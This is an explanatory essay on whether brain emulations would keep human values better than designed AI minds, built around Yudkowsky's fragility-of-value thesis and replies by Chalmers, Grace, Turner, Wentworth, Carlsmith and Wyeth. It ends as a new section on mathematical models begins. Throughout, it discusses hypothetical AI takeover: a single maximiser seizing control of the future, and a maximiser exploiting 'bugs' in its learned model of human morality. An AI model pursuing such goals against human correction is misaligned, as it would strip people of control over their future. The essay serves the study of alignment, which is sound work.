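# The fragility of human values as an argument for brain emulations over designed minds

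## The argument in five premises and where it came from

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet. The philosopher David Chalmers describes two possible ways to do it in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Engineers could replace parts of a living brain over time until no biology remained, or scan the brain and load the result into a computer. An emulation would be software, and Shulman points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that people could copy it cheaply and that the copies would then develop separately.

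Definitions differ on how close the copy has to be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, follows the usage in Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), and requires only that the model simulate the brain's internal processes in enough detail to give approximately the same patterns of behaviour. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an undated talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, requires a copy so exact that it has your behaviours, your goals and your voice. The difference matters here because a model could approximately match someone's behaviour and still lack a value that the person rarely has occasion to act on.

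Chalmers thinks emulation is possible because the brain is a machine made of law-governed parts, people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely, and a close simulation of a human brain would behave as intelligently as a human does. Critics have attacked each step. John Searle, for instance, argued that a simulated brain need not have a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but adds that systems that behave superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

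A designed mind is an AI whose goals come from programming or training. (Chalmers calls this "non-human-based AI", and other authors call it "de novo AI".) Today's large language models would ordinarily count as designed minds, but they learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and people dispute whether that makes them partly human-derived.

The comparison matters because, if some future mind can rearrange most of the world, what that mind wants will determine most of what happens. Salamon says that smarter agents rearrange the world more deeply, and contrasts our ancestors' chipped stone tools with our laptops.

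### The five premises

Writers seldom lay the whole argument out in one place. Assembled from its various sources, it has five premises:

1. Complexity. People care about many separate things for their own sake, and no short set of rules sums them up.

2. Fragility. If a powerful mind strongly optimises the future for slightly wrong values, the result will be worth little by the right ones.

3. Copying. An emulation inherits every component of its original's values, including the ones nobody has ever written down.

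4. Specification. A designed mind will miss some components, because its makers have to supply them and do not know them all.

5. Stability. The copied values last while the emulation ages, multiplies, speeds up and alters itself.

The conclusion is that people should prefer emulations to designed minds, because a future controlled by emulations would keep what people value, while one controlled by designed minds would lose most of it.

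That conclusion contains two claims. One is that human-derived minds (those made by copying or modifying a human one) keep human values. This claim requires only copying and stability. Even if human values turned out to be simple, a faithful copy would still carry them.

The other claim is that only human-derived minds keep human values. It depends on the specification premise, which is plausible mostly because of the complexity premise, since a competent team could hardly overlook a component of human values if there were only two. The fragility premise makes such an omission serious. Without it, a designed mind that missed a component would produce a future only somewhat worse than the best available, and few people would go to the trouble of scanning brains to avoid that.

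Either claim could be true while the other is false. Emulation and careful training might both preserve human values, in which case the argument gives no reason to prefer emulations. Or it might be that no designed mind can hold human values and emulations lose them too, in which case both options would be bad.

The fragility premise counts against emulations as well as designed minds. If losing one component of human values ruins the future, then a scan that misses one component ruins it, and so does a long period of change that gradually removes one. Someone who believes in severe fragility can therefore favor emulations only if they expect near-perfect copying and near-perfect stability. A milder version of the premise makes a sloppy emulation acceptable, but it also gives less reason to fear a slightly misdesigned AI. The argument needs a reason to think that an emulation's errors would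 be smaller or less harmful than a designed mind's.

### Ten digits, one of them wrong

People often confuse the complexity of human values with their fragility. *Complexity of Value*, an entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, uses a phone number to illustrate the difference. If you dial nine of ten digits correctly, you reach a stranger or nobody, rather than someone 90% similar to your friend.

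The entry defines complexity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A number made of ten sevens has a short description ("seven, ten times"), while an arbitrary number has no description shorter than itself. The entry claims that human values resemble the arbitrary number. As evidence, it reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, power, freedom, adventure and good reputation. It ends in "etc.", which is worrying because nobody knows how much that covers.

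Fragility, unlike complexity, is about how much harm one wrong digit does. A digital photograph takes millions of digits to describe, yet one bad pixel does it no harm. An office extension has only two digits, but getting one wrong still connects you to the wrong desk. Complexity alone therefore need not be dangerous, since a mind with a long and slightly garbled list of human values might still produce a good future with slight flaws. The danger comes from combining the two, because complexity makes an error likely and fragility means that even a small error can do serious harm.

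The comparison with a phone number overstates the case a little, because every digit of a phone number is critical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave the fragility thesis its best-known statement, claims only that more than one component of human value is critical in this way, and he says outright that not every loss would be fatal. LessWrong defines the thesis as the claim that losing a small part of our values could lead to results most of us would find unacceptable. Yudkowsky's version is that a future without the right inheritance contains almost nothing of worth. This is a stronger claim, because an unacceptable future could easily still have a good deal of worth in it.

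The complexity premise is also open to question. Nobody has measured the Kolmogorov complexity of human values, and strictly nobody could, because no general procedure computes that quantity. The premise therefore rests on lists of values like Frankena's and on the repeated failure of shorter lists. The LessWrong entry also concedes that the morally relevant values might form a smaller, manageable subset of everything people want.

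### How fear of wrong goals became a case for emulation

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that any future will be nearly worthless unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals. He supports this claim by imagining minds that have almost all of human value but lack a single component, such as the dislike of repetition.

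Much of the essay answers the objection that the thesis is parochial, and that the future could just as well belong to strange beings with interests of their own. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy of beings he could never understand, and would count it as a success. But the taste for variety and strangeness is itself a human value, which a machine built to maximise paperclips does not share. If nothing that holds this value has any power, nothing will bring the variety about. He also rejects the hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would notice its values were defective and repair them, because it would be judging by the values it already had.

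The essay mostly states its conclusion without trying to prove it. Yudkowsky says the full defence runs through about three-quarters of his earlier posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The thesis also doesn't favour emulations by itself. It requires detailed inheritance from human morals by any route, so a designed mind would qualify if its makers could transmit the values accurately enough. The argument for preferring emulations adds the premise that designers can't do this.

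Some readers took that step within about a year. On 1 March 2010, a contributor to LessWrong proposed emulation as a hedge against badly designed AI. The contributor argued that designing a safe AI would require reverse-engineering human morality, whereas many fairly stable and sane intelligences already exist and we would only need to speed them up. The post compared a world where scientists give internet access to an AI they believe to be friendly with one where they upload a thousand engineers, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. If a few of the uploads turned out to be sociopaths, the rest could restrain them. This part of the argument relies on the number of uploads and their ability to check one another, so it would have some force even if values were quite robust.

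In the discussion that followed, one commenter gave a reason to expect smaller errors from emulation, which is what the argument most needs. The commenter wrote that emulation is relatively all-or-nothing: designers of an ordinary AI will feel tempted to trade safety for speed, but an emulation that works at all will be relatively close to the desired motivations. The reasoning seems to be that a hurried team can make a designed mind competent without getting its goals right, while an emulation gets both from the same scan. A scan good enough to produce a working emulation of an engineer has probably also captured what she cares about.

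That is a decent argument, probably the best in the early debate, but it rests on a guess about how copying fails. The same commenter conceded that "emulation brain damage" was possible, but expected its effects to be milder than those of a rushed AI design. Another participant feared that a slightly wrong model of neural function would produce a capable copy with a sociopath's motives. Neither had data to support their prediction. Others in the thread doubted that uploads would keep human values for long, because those that altered themselves to grow fastest would crowd out the rest.

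The participants also distinguished wanting emulation to come first from trying to make it come first. One reported that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute agreed that emulations before AI would probably be better, though further analysis might change that judgement. The same person was much less sure about speeding up the research, because the neuroscience might lead to powerful AI before it produced a working emulation. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a later post in favour of brain mapping, shows that the split has lasted. It describes the usual view among people worried about AI as "desirable but unrealistic", and says emulation is attractive because "we kinda know what we're getting".

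### Chalmers on starting values

Chalmers stated the idea in an academic journal the same year. He distinguishes AI made by extending or emulating humans from AI designed some other way, and says the former will likely have "the same basic values as their human sources". He expects differences in less basic values. For example, a basic wish for self-preservation, which original and copy share, might lead emulations to put emulations ahead of biological people. Making many copies of one person or deliberately tampering with emulations would widen such differences. Still, he thinks human-based systems could lead to a world that broadly conforms to human values, including the bad parts, which are at least imperfections "that we understand well".

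This is much more cautious than the copying premise. Chalmers speaks of basic values and broad conformity, but someone who accepts strong fragility needs more than that. Chalmers sees much to be said for emulation from the standpoint of human self-interest, but he thinks the moral calculus could go either way, because the alternative might create an objectively better species.

He comes close to asserting the specification premise about designed minds. Designers could give an AI the higher-order goal of fulfilling human values, but would then have to stop it from meeting that goal by changing what humans value. They could instead make it value particular things directly, such as science, peace and justice, but would then have to avoid competing with it for those things. They have even less control if the AI gets its values by learning or evolution. Leaving something out of an AI's values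 is enough to do harm. If an AI values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, we have no reason to expect humans to survive.

Two of his qualifications affect the whole argument. He warns that approved starting values might not survive the steps up to superintelligence, in human-based AI or any other kind, so he does not grant that values would stay stable. He also notes that the discussion follows David Hume in assuming that intelligence and values are independent. If Immanuel Kant was right that some values are more rational than others, a sufficiently intelligent designed mind might arrive at good values that its makers never gave it. Specifying values would then matter less, and so would copying them, because an emulation that grew more intelligent might give up its original values after reasoning about them.

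### Muehlhauser and Helm on why values are hard to write down

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) give the fullest early defence of complexity and specification in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They ask the reader to imagine a Golem Genie, an unstoppable being that will return in fifty years and permanently enforce, throughout the universe, whatever consistent moral principles the reader gives it. The Genie takes its instructions literally and can reach its goals by methods no human would expect.

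They then consider what the genie would do if given different moral theories. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating a single best experience. Told to minimise human suffering, it would find a painless way to kill everyone. If it were told to satisfy human desires, which conflict and are often incoherent, the easiest course may be to rewire everybody to want only to lie quietly on the ground. They think rules do no better, because "do not harm humans" leaves the genie to decide what counts as harm or as a human.

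This shows that several one-line theories fail when something very powerful and very literal applies them. A theory with thirty well-chosen clauses might do better, and Muehlhauser and Helm say they cannot show that every theory fails. They list about a dozen they have not examined and invite readers to test these themselves.

Their other evidence comes from psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Few noticed, and those who missed the switch explained why they had chosen that face. Other work suggests that several valuation processes compete in the brain, some based on habit and others on planning, and that the brain often encodes a thing's value relative to a shifting reference point.

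The photograph experiment supports the specification premise well, since people who cannot report why they chose a face will not be able to list everything they value. It supports the complexity premise less well. An intricate mechanism can serve a simple end, so findings about how the brain computes value do not show how many things it ultimately values.

Muehlhauser and Helm do not recommend emulation, which they set aside in a footnote for reasons of space. They propose value extrapolation, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had, and giving the AI those values. They suggest that such values might be simpler and easier to specify than present ones, because reflection would strip out some accidents of evolution and culture. If so, complexity may be a feature only of people's present values, which are the ones a brain scan copies.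 They also do not think an AI could safely learn values from examples, because it may generalise from an accidental pattern in them and because a superintelligent machine will create situations that no example covers. Whether they are right about this matters a lot, since most AI developers now train their systems on examples of human language and judgement.

### Wyeth's definitions

Wyeth (2025) gives the most precise recent statement of the position in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. He splits it into a sufficiency claim and a necessity claim, each with a weak and a strong form. He defines one agent as aligned with another when it acts in the other's interests as the other sees them.

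| Claim | What it states | Wyeth's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident |
| Strong upload sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment between an emulation and its original is possible | Approximately true for some people, not all |
| Weak upload necessity | It is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of her, explicit or implicit, is at its core | Defends it against counterexamples |
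| Strong upload necessity | No perfectly aligned successor is possible except an emulation | "Reasonably plausible", with a decent chance of holding for nearly everyone |

His case for sufficiency rests mostly on introspection about how he himself would behave. He writes that he would not exploit his own emulation and does not think that, as an emulation, he would scheme against his original. Both would want to protect the same family and to know the answers to the same mathematical questions. If the emulation became the single dominant power in the world, he expects it would guard the original carefully. He grants that torture, or running a mind ten thousand times faster than everything around it, could break the bond between them. He also suspects that without countermeasures an emulation drifts from its original, so strong sufficiency decays into weak sufficiency or sometimes something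 worse. Of the five premises, he more or less accepts copying and doubts stability.

Wyeth gives two main reasons for thinking that uploading is necessary. The first is that he has never seen another convincing plan for alignment, though many capable people have tried to find one. This is evidence, but we would also expect a young field to have failed so far if the problem were merely hard. The second, more interesting reason is that people's values often refer to the people who hold them. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems himself, so an outside agent that solved them for him would not give him what he wants. He recognises that this is also a problem for emulation, because the copy has to reinterpret "I" as referring to itself, and for some people's values that may fail.

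He then considers counterexamples. Altruists seem to act for others without emulating them, but he thinks they usually care less about those people than those people care about themselves. Parents are aligned with their children partly because they shape what the children want. Close friends do seem aligned, and he suggests that the closeness of a friendship is the level of detail in which each friend can simulate the other. He admits that a truly selfless altruist may be an exception, and he knows of no airtight mathematical argument on either side.

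The word "implicit" in weak necessity means that a designed mind can succeed, but only by coming to contain an upload. Suppose an AI learned a woman's preferences correctly by watching her. Wyeth predicts that its internal model of her would by then have grown into a full emulation. Including "implicit" makes the claim easier to defend, but less useful to anyone who wants to choose scanning over training. Wyeth's own plan is also a form of training, in which a program learns to imitate a particular person with the help of recordings from that person's brain.

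Wyeth also disagrees with nearly everyone above about whose values are at stake. Chalmers writes of human values and Salamon of "our values", but Wyeth says he does not believe in "human values" at all, calls the idea Platonism, and argues only for aligning one agent with one person. The copying premise seems to support no more than that, since a scan of one brain yields one person's values. A conclusion about humanity requires either that different people's values overlap greatly or that many different people are emulated. Wyeth would choose the second, and says he would want to live in a world of competing human emulations.

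## Thought experiments about a missing value and a different human

Yudkowsky defends the fragility premise mainly by imagining minds that each lack one component of human values. In *Value is Fragile* he describes three, each powerful enough to arrange the future as it prefers.

### Three minds with one thing missing

The first mind lacks boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing again and again. It finds the single experience that scores highest on its remaining values and replays it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach. This future is a loss only if repetition reduces value, so that the second replay is worth much less than the first and the billionth is worth practically nothing. Someone who thinks a wonderful hour is just as wonderful the next time would consider this future very good.

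The case also assumes that the mind's other values would not make up for the missing boredom, which is less obviously true. A mind with the rest of Frankena's list would still want knowledge and adventure, and it could not learn one fact twice or have an adventure whose every turn it remembered. It would replay the same experience endlessly only if it wiped its memory between rounds and didn't mind, or if losing boredom had also diminished its love of knowledge. Yudkowsky describes the deletion as "just this one thing", but boredom may be part of several other values.

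His essay *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month in 2009, shows how complex this component is. People want to grow bored of replaying one level of a video game, even if the pixels change colour each time, but not of breathing or thinking, which they do constantly. Yudkowsky suggests that boredom should not apply to the lowest-level activities, such as breathing, or the highest-level ones, such as learning from evidence. People want novelty in the activities between these, where "novel" means roughly that there is still something to learn. A designer could therefore give a mind a taste for novelty but get wrong what counts as novel. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find an old game new again when its pixels change shade, and whose civilisation would seem to us to do one thing forever.

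The second mind knows which feelings humans enjoy most, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It gives itself the feeling of having made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. It does this because its goals don't favour the real events, and the feelings alone are presumably easier to produce. (Philosophers call this kind of scenario an experience machine, after Robert Nozick's thought experiment.) Calling this a loss assumes that such feelings are worth little when they are false.

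Yudkowsky adds that this future would be repetitive too, since the mind only feels that it is encountering new things. Some of the horror therefore comes from repetition, as in the first case. A cleaner test would be an experience machine with endlessly varied contents, in which many minds led long, happy, interesting but mistaken lives. Many people would still object, but probably fewer would call it worthless.

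The third mind has every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. The thought experiment works only if a universe without conscious beings is worth nothing, which many people will grant, and if a mind could do all this without being conscious. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether that second condition is possible. If consciousness comes automatically with sufficiently intelligent thought, a mind that placed no value on it would produce it anyway.

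This case is awkward for the argument for emulations. Suppose Searle is right that a simulated brain need not have a mind. Emulations could then perfectly copy the value humans place on conscious experience, devote the whole future to it, and still leave a universe with no one conscious in it.

All three cases treat the components of value as numbers to multiply. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on novelty, on contact with reality and on conscious experience. If novelty falls to zero, the average of the three scores is still 0.6, but their product is zero. When Yudkowsky claims that a single blow can shatter all value, he is treating at least the critical components as multiplying. He offers no proof that value works this way, but describes the future and expects the reader to recoil from it.

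Not every reader of *In Praise of Boredom* agreed. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Eliezer's. He wrote that many people are happy to go on winning by the same method year after year, and that they want a new car or a promotion as a sign of status. Another reader saw no reason not to collapse into "orgasmium" (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible) once we had met our duty to prevent suffering elsewhere. A third replied to Hanson that those repetitive lives do vary from year to year, and that the people who live them would find real video-game repetition unbearable. That is probably true of most people, but it gives the second reader no reason to change their mind.

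### Would boredom grow back by itself?

One might object that the first case could never happen, because boredom is useful. An agent that never got bored would never find anything better to do, so any capable mind would have to regain boredom or lose out to minds that had it.

Yudkowsky replies with a trade-off that AI researchers call exploration versus exploitation. An agent can use the best option it has found or try others in the hope of finding a better one. People try many restaurants when they are new in town and go back to a favourite when they are about to leave. *In Praise of Boredom* applies this to a machine whose only goal is paperclips. At first it devotes much of its resources to research into mining and manufacture. As the research yields less, it shifts those resources to production, repeating the most efficient method it knows.

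For example, suppose the machine can make 100 paperclips per unit of energy, and more research could raise that to 101 at best. The research is worthwhile only if it uses less than about one per cent of the machine's remaining energy. Once the machine has found the best possible method, further research would waste energy that it could use to make paperclips, and it has no aversion to repeating the same work for billions of years.

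People still get bored and want new things after novelty has stopped being useful, much as they still enjoy sex when they use contraception. Yudkowsky thinks that in both cases evolution turned a useful policy into something people want for its own sake. Another mind could follow the policy without wanting it for its own sake.

His reply assumes a fairly settled world. A mind with inventive rivals or changing surroundings could never stop exploring. But it would still explore only as much as it needed to compete, and that exploration might not resemble anything humans enjoy. So the reply refutes the claim that every capable mind must come to share our boredom, but it doesn't show that any particular designed mind would lack it.

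### A face without nostrils

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubted that these cases show human values to be fragile. In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), she points out that the usual illustrations leave a value out entirely. Someone writes down what a good future contains, forgets consciousness, and gets a universe without any. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. People who write descriptions by hand do make that kind of mistake, but a program that has learned from many pictures of faces makes a different kind, and its faces usually look very much like faces.

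Grace objects that Yudkowsky picked three errors he expected to be disastrous, so his examples are weak evidence about what a typical small error in a set of values would do. She expects that an AI that learned what human flourishing looks like from many scenarios would miss human values by some distance, but would come much closer than a handwritten list. She thinks even the list might be decent if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years, instead of one writer spending an hour imagining how it could fail.

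This weakens the specification premise. If makers can transmit components that they never listed, it matters much less that nobody has a complete list.

One commenter on Grace's essay disliked the comparison with faces, and suspected that any maximiser would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. When a program generates a face, it produces a typical one. A maximiser would instead search all possible images for the one the program scores as most face-like, and that image might not look like a face at all. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about a mind that aims for ordinary good futures than about one that maximises a learned score.

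She also doubts that one mind will suddenly take over. If AI systems instead become a growing part of a world that people can still adjust, the outcome depends on how fast they gain influence and how fast people correct them. The world already contains plenty of agents that are not aligned with broad human values, including corporations and some strange individuals, and laws and social pressures keep them roughly in line. By the time AI controls most decisions, its values might be close enough to ours that we would recognise its future as "a wondrous utopia, just not the very best". She doesn't estimate these speeds, but says they are empirical quantities and that she had seen little analysis of them.

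Yudkowsky himself accepts that a mind could differ somewhat from ours and still have much of what we value. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he calls any such list a fool's errand. Losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future, but we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few. Their boredom would only have to be similar enough to ours that each civilisation would find the other worth visiting. If that is right, there might be few enough critical components for a careful designer to attempt.

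### Fragile to which change, and in what world?

In *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner says that Grace and her commenters were partly arguing about different propositions. He writes that fragility measures sensitivity, or how much a change alters the outcome as judged by human values. A claim that value is fragile therefore needs to specify a starting state, a kind of change to that state, and the dynamics, which are the rules for how the world develops after the change.

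The same error can do very different amounts of harm, depending on the kind of system it affects and how events unfold around that system. A flaw in the goal that someone writes into a utility maximiser is a different kind of change from a flaw in the training of a system that learns human values. Turner imagines a society that had learned to manage the effects of machine learning before anyone deployed the systems that recommend posts and videos. That society would have lost less of its attention and its control over the future to flaws in those systems. Two people can therefore agree about human values and still disagree about fragility, because one expects a single maximiser to seize control and the other expects many partly aligned systems under continual correction.

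Turner defends Yudkowsky's thesis on this reading and supplies a step that the original mostly leaves out. He argues that a future that nothing steers towards human values would contain almost nothing of worth, rather than just less than it could, because even a decent world by human standards uses resources, and agents with most other goals would do better to use those resources differently. The argument works well for a mind that wants paperclips, but less well for one that shares nearly all our values, since many of its goals would call for the same things ours do.

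He also mentions a theorem that, in a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, an agent that is maximally uncertain about the true goal cannot guarantee that it will lose less than half of the value it could have achieved. Losing half would be serious, but much less serious than losing everything.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that he would rather leave the dynamics out, because he wants an answer about human values that people can work out once and reuse in many scenarios. He thinks a measure of distance is missing, and that "slightly wrong" means nothing without a way to tell small differences from large ones. Two futures that seem close to a person may be far apart in an AI's concepts, and vice versa. For example, if companies run by AI dominated the economy, two outcomes might count as close because they were equally profitable, even if people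 could breathe in only one of them.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a correct statement of human values, which changes roughly one bit but makes the worst possible world the goal. The text also stresses that small changes usually have small effects.

In his exchange with Turner, Wentworth sketches a toy model of how both can be true. It describes small departures from the best possible state of the world. Each direction of departure has a curvature λ, which measures how sharply true value falls in that direction, and moving a distance *d* reduces value by about ½λ*d*². With a curvature of 100, a step of length 1 reduces value by 50 units. With a curvature of 0.01, it reduces value by 0.005. A wrong utility function moves the optimum, and the loss depends on the direction of the move as well as its length, so value is fragile in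 directions of high curvature and robust in directions of low curvature.

Wentworth says the model has a very long list of problems. One is presumably that it describes only small departures, whereas a universe of replayed bliss is a large one. But the model makes the comparison between emulations and designed minds more precise. Each method of making minds will produce its own pattern of errors, and the question is which pattern avoids the steep directions. For a brain scan, the natural measure of distance would be something like the number of misread connections. Nobody knows how that number relates to how far the person's values would shift.

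### People who would choose the worthless future

Grace thinks slight errors may be harmless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks what follows if they are not. His argument about parity between humans and AIs goes roughly like this:

1. Extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a future worth almost nothing by the right ones.
2. The reasons for believing this apply to any slight difference in values, wherever it comes from.
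3. People's values differ from one another at least slightly, even after careful thought.
4. So if one person's values drove the future by extreme optimisation, the result would be worth almost nothing to most other people.

The first step relies on extremal Goodhart, the idea that a measure which tracks a goal in ordinary cases stops tracking it at extreme scores. Carlsmith points out that this idea, as usually stated, doesn't limit which differences it covers. It rules out non-human minds, and he wonders how many human minds it also rules out.

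For the third step, he returns to Yudkowsky's own examples. Some of his friends would be happy to see the best experience repeated forever, or to have people live in experience machines. A few people he knows are much less excited than Yudkowsky about the link between consciousness and moral importance. He admits that he moves in strange circles, so these cases are little evidence of how common such views are. But they show that a human mind with no component removed can endorse a future that Yudkowsky calls worthless.

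People who agree about everyday life can still want very different things at the extremes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They read the same blogs and reason in similar ways, but Carlsmith says that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a long stretch of track, where it doesn't matter which train you take, and then run to opposite ends of the map. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) also quotes Alexander, and lists the spread of human values as a separate argument that AI poses an existential risk.

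Carlsmith is writing about people, but the copying premise extends his argument to emulations. If an emulation inherits every component of one person's values, it also inherits whatever sets that person apart. A perfect copy of one of his friends, given control of everything, might deliberately build the second of Yudkowsky's three futures. Better scanning would not help, because the friend's own values would be wrong for nearly everyone else. A supporter of emulation who accepts all four steps has to say whose brain to scan, and by those steps the only safe choice is their own. Carlsmith notes that the same logic applies even to a person's later self, since someone's values may shift slightly after a book, a love affair or indigestion.

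He does not accept this conclusion himself. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips, and that everyone should be wary of judging others by what they would do as rulers of the universe. He attributes much of the danger to imagining any single agent with that much power.

One reader objected that if the argument were sound, population growth would be bad for us, because it fills the world with people whose values differ from ours. But the first step of the argument is about agents that optimise to extremes. Ordinary people do not, and in everyday life their aims overlap a great deal. For example, nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The objection does show that the parity argument has little bearing on a world in which emulations live much as people do now.

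Someone who is confident that a decent stranger's ideal future would be pretty good accepts that slightly different values do not always ruin the future. Carlsmith suggests that such cases may offer clues about how bad a future different sorts of AI would produce. Anyone who makes an exception for humans needs a reason that applies to emulations but not to carefully trained AIs.

### Would reflection bring people together?

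The usual reason is that people disagree because they are ignorant or confused, and would mostly agree if they thought for long enough. An agent's "values on reflection" are what it would endorse with full information and after careful thought, much like the extrapolated values that Muehlhauser and Helm want to give an AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) had already proposed that a friendly AI should aim at what people would want on reflection, limited to the wishes on which they would agree.

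Some disagreements do look like this. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky imagines Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong because he believes God forbade it in the Bible. If Bob is mistaken about God, better information would remove his reason. Carlsmith's friends are harder to explain. They know that life in an experience machine would be false and they don't mind, so it's not obvious what fact they are missing.

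Carlsmith calls robust convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. In later writing he separates two claims. "Value fragility" is the claim that if two agents' values still differ slightly after they have finished reflecting, a future intensely optimised for one agent's values will by default be quite low in value for the other. "Extremely non-convergent reflection" is the claim that agents whose desires and convictions differ slightly before they reflect will end up with at least somewhat different values. The parity argument requires both, because fragility does no harm between people who reach the same values on reflection, and any differences that remain don't matter much if value is robust.

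His best guess is that the second claim is false. He expects that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values on reflection. This is encouraging for emulation, because a slightly faulty copy of someone is such a variation, but only if the copy does reflect and acts on the result. It is also less relevant to two strangers, who differ by more than a scanning error. His only comment on strangers is that, when he hazily imagines the ideal futures of various humans, he would not be surprised if they turned out pretty great by his own standards.

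He doesn't think value fragility holds for every pair of agents either. Someone who wants at least one paperclip would be happy with a universe run by a paperclip maximiser, though the maximiser would not be happy with a universe run by that person. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips or plain rock.

The case for preferring emulations depends on whether people's values converge on reflection, and why. If reflection leads all sorts of minds to the same values, a designed mind would reach them too, and emulation is unnecessary. If humans converge because of peculiarities of the human mind, emulations have a real advantage. If each person ends up with different values, an emulation represents only the values of the person it was copied from. Only the second possibility supports the case for emulations, and it requires convergence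 to be strong among humans and weak beyond them.

### What shared biology does and doesn't settle

Shared biology is the obvious candidate for those peculiarities. Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and societies raise them in broadly similar ways. Carlsmith grants this, and grants that it doesn't apply to AIs, but replies that nobody has shown the similarities to be large enough. The two kinds of utilitarian share human biology and much else, and still want opposite things.

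Similar machinery can also produce different goals if it gets them from experience. One LessWrong commenter imagined a machine that makes copies of whatever object you first hand it. If you give one such machine a paperclip and an identical machine a pencil, the first will always make paperclips and the second will always make pencils. People are less malleable than that, but something in their upbringing seems to shape what they value for its own sake.

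Selfishness causes a different problem. Bob's and Sally's brains may work in exactly the same way, and this puts them in conflict because each wants good things for themselves. This is Wyeth's problem with the word "I" on a larger scale, since an emulation of Bob would want good things for itself. Carlsmith mentions the hope that selfish desires can be fully satisfied, so that a very rich agent would turn to impartial ones, but he asks why designers couldn't then give an AI selfish desires that can be fully satisfied too.

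Biology may help more because many people care intrinsically about how things go for others by those others' own standards. Carlsmith calls this niceness and thinks a moderate amount of it could easily make value fragility false, because a nice agent that optimises hard for its own values would be optimising partly for everyone else's. An emulation of a kind person would inherit this niceness, but it would have to survive the emulation gaining enormous power, and a designed mind could in principle have it too.

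### Good, though far from the best

The remaining reply to the parity argument is that people's values will always differ but may overlap enough for almost everyone to get a good future, though nobody would get their ideal one. This is Grace's wondrous utopia again, and whether it answers the argument depends on what we compare it with.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare possible futures with the best one people could achieve, and they think the outlook is poor by that standard. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it rates a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and "fussy" if it does not. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, and they see little reason to expect reflection to make people's views more easygoing. Like Yudkowsky, they suggest that value may depend on many factors multiplied together, so that doing badly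 on one loses most of the total. They conclude that most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures.

If they are right, an emulation whose values only partly match yours will probably miss most of what you could have had. But you could still have a very good life. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren or hollow. Even with all its harm and pain removed, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

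Yudkowsky's argument requires more than a future that falls short of the best. He says that the future would look dull and pointless, and that you wouldn't mourn its loss. A world of healthy, free and mostly happy people, run by an emulation with odd tastes in art, would not be like that, even if it fell far short of the best. The overlap between people's values can therefore answer the charge that emulations would ruin the future for everyone but their originals, provided the emulations keep the critical components of those values and don't push their peculiarities to the limit. The same would be true of a designed mind that met this condition.

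A narrow target can still be worth aiming at, because the number of ways to fail is a poor guide to the odds of success when someone competent is trying to succeed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, from the same series, observes that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

The same applies to Yudkowsky's three minds. If a reader agrees that a universe of one replayed experience would be worthless, Yudkowsky has shown that losing a single component of value can remove nearly all of a future's worth. Carlsmith's friends show that an intact human mind might choose such a future. A vivid example is enough to support these claims because they are only about what is possible. The likelihood of such a loss depends on which errors scanning or training makes, how hard the resulting mind optimises, and whether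 anyone can still correct it, and nobody can learn these things by imagining the result.

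## Mathematical models of an incomplete set of values

In his three thought experiments, Yudkowsky stipulates how hard each mind optimises and what is wrong with its goals. Researchers can vary both in mathematical models, which they have used in several papers since 2018 to study when a slightly wrong goal does serious harm.

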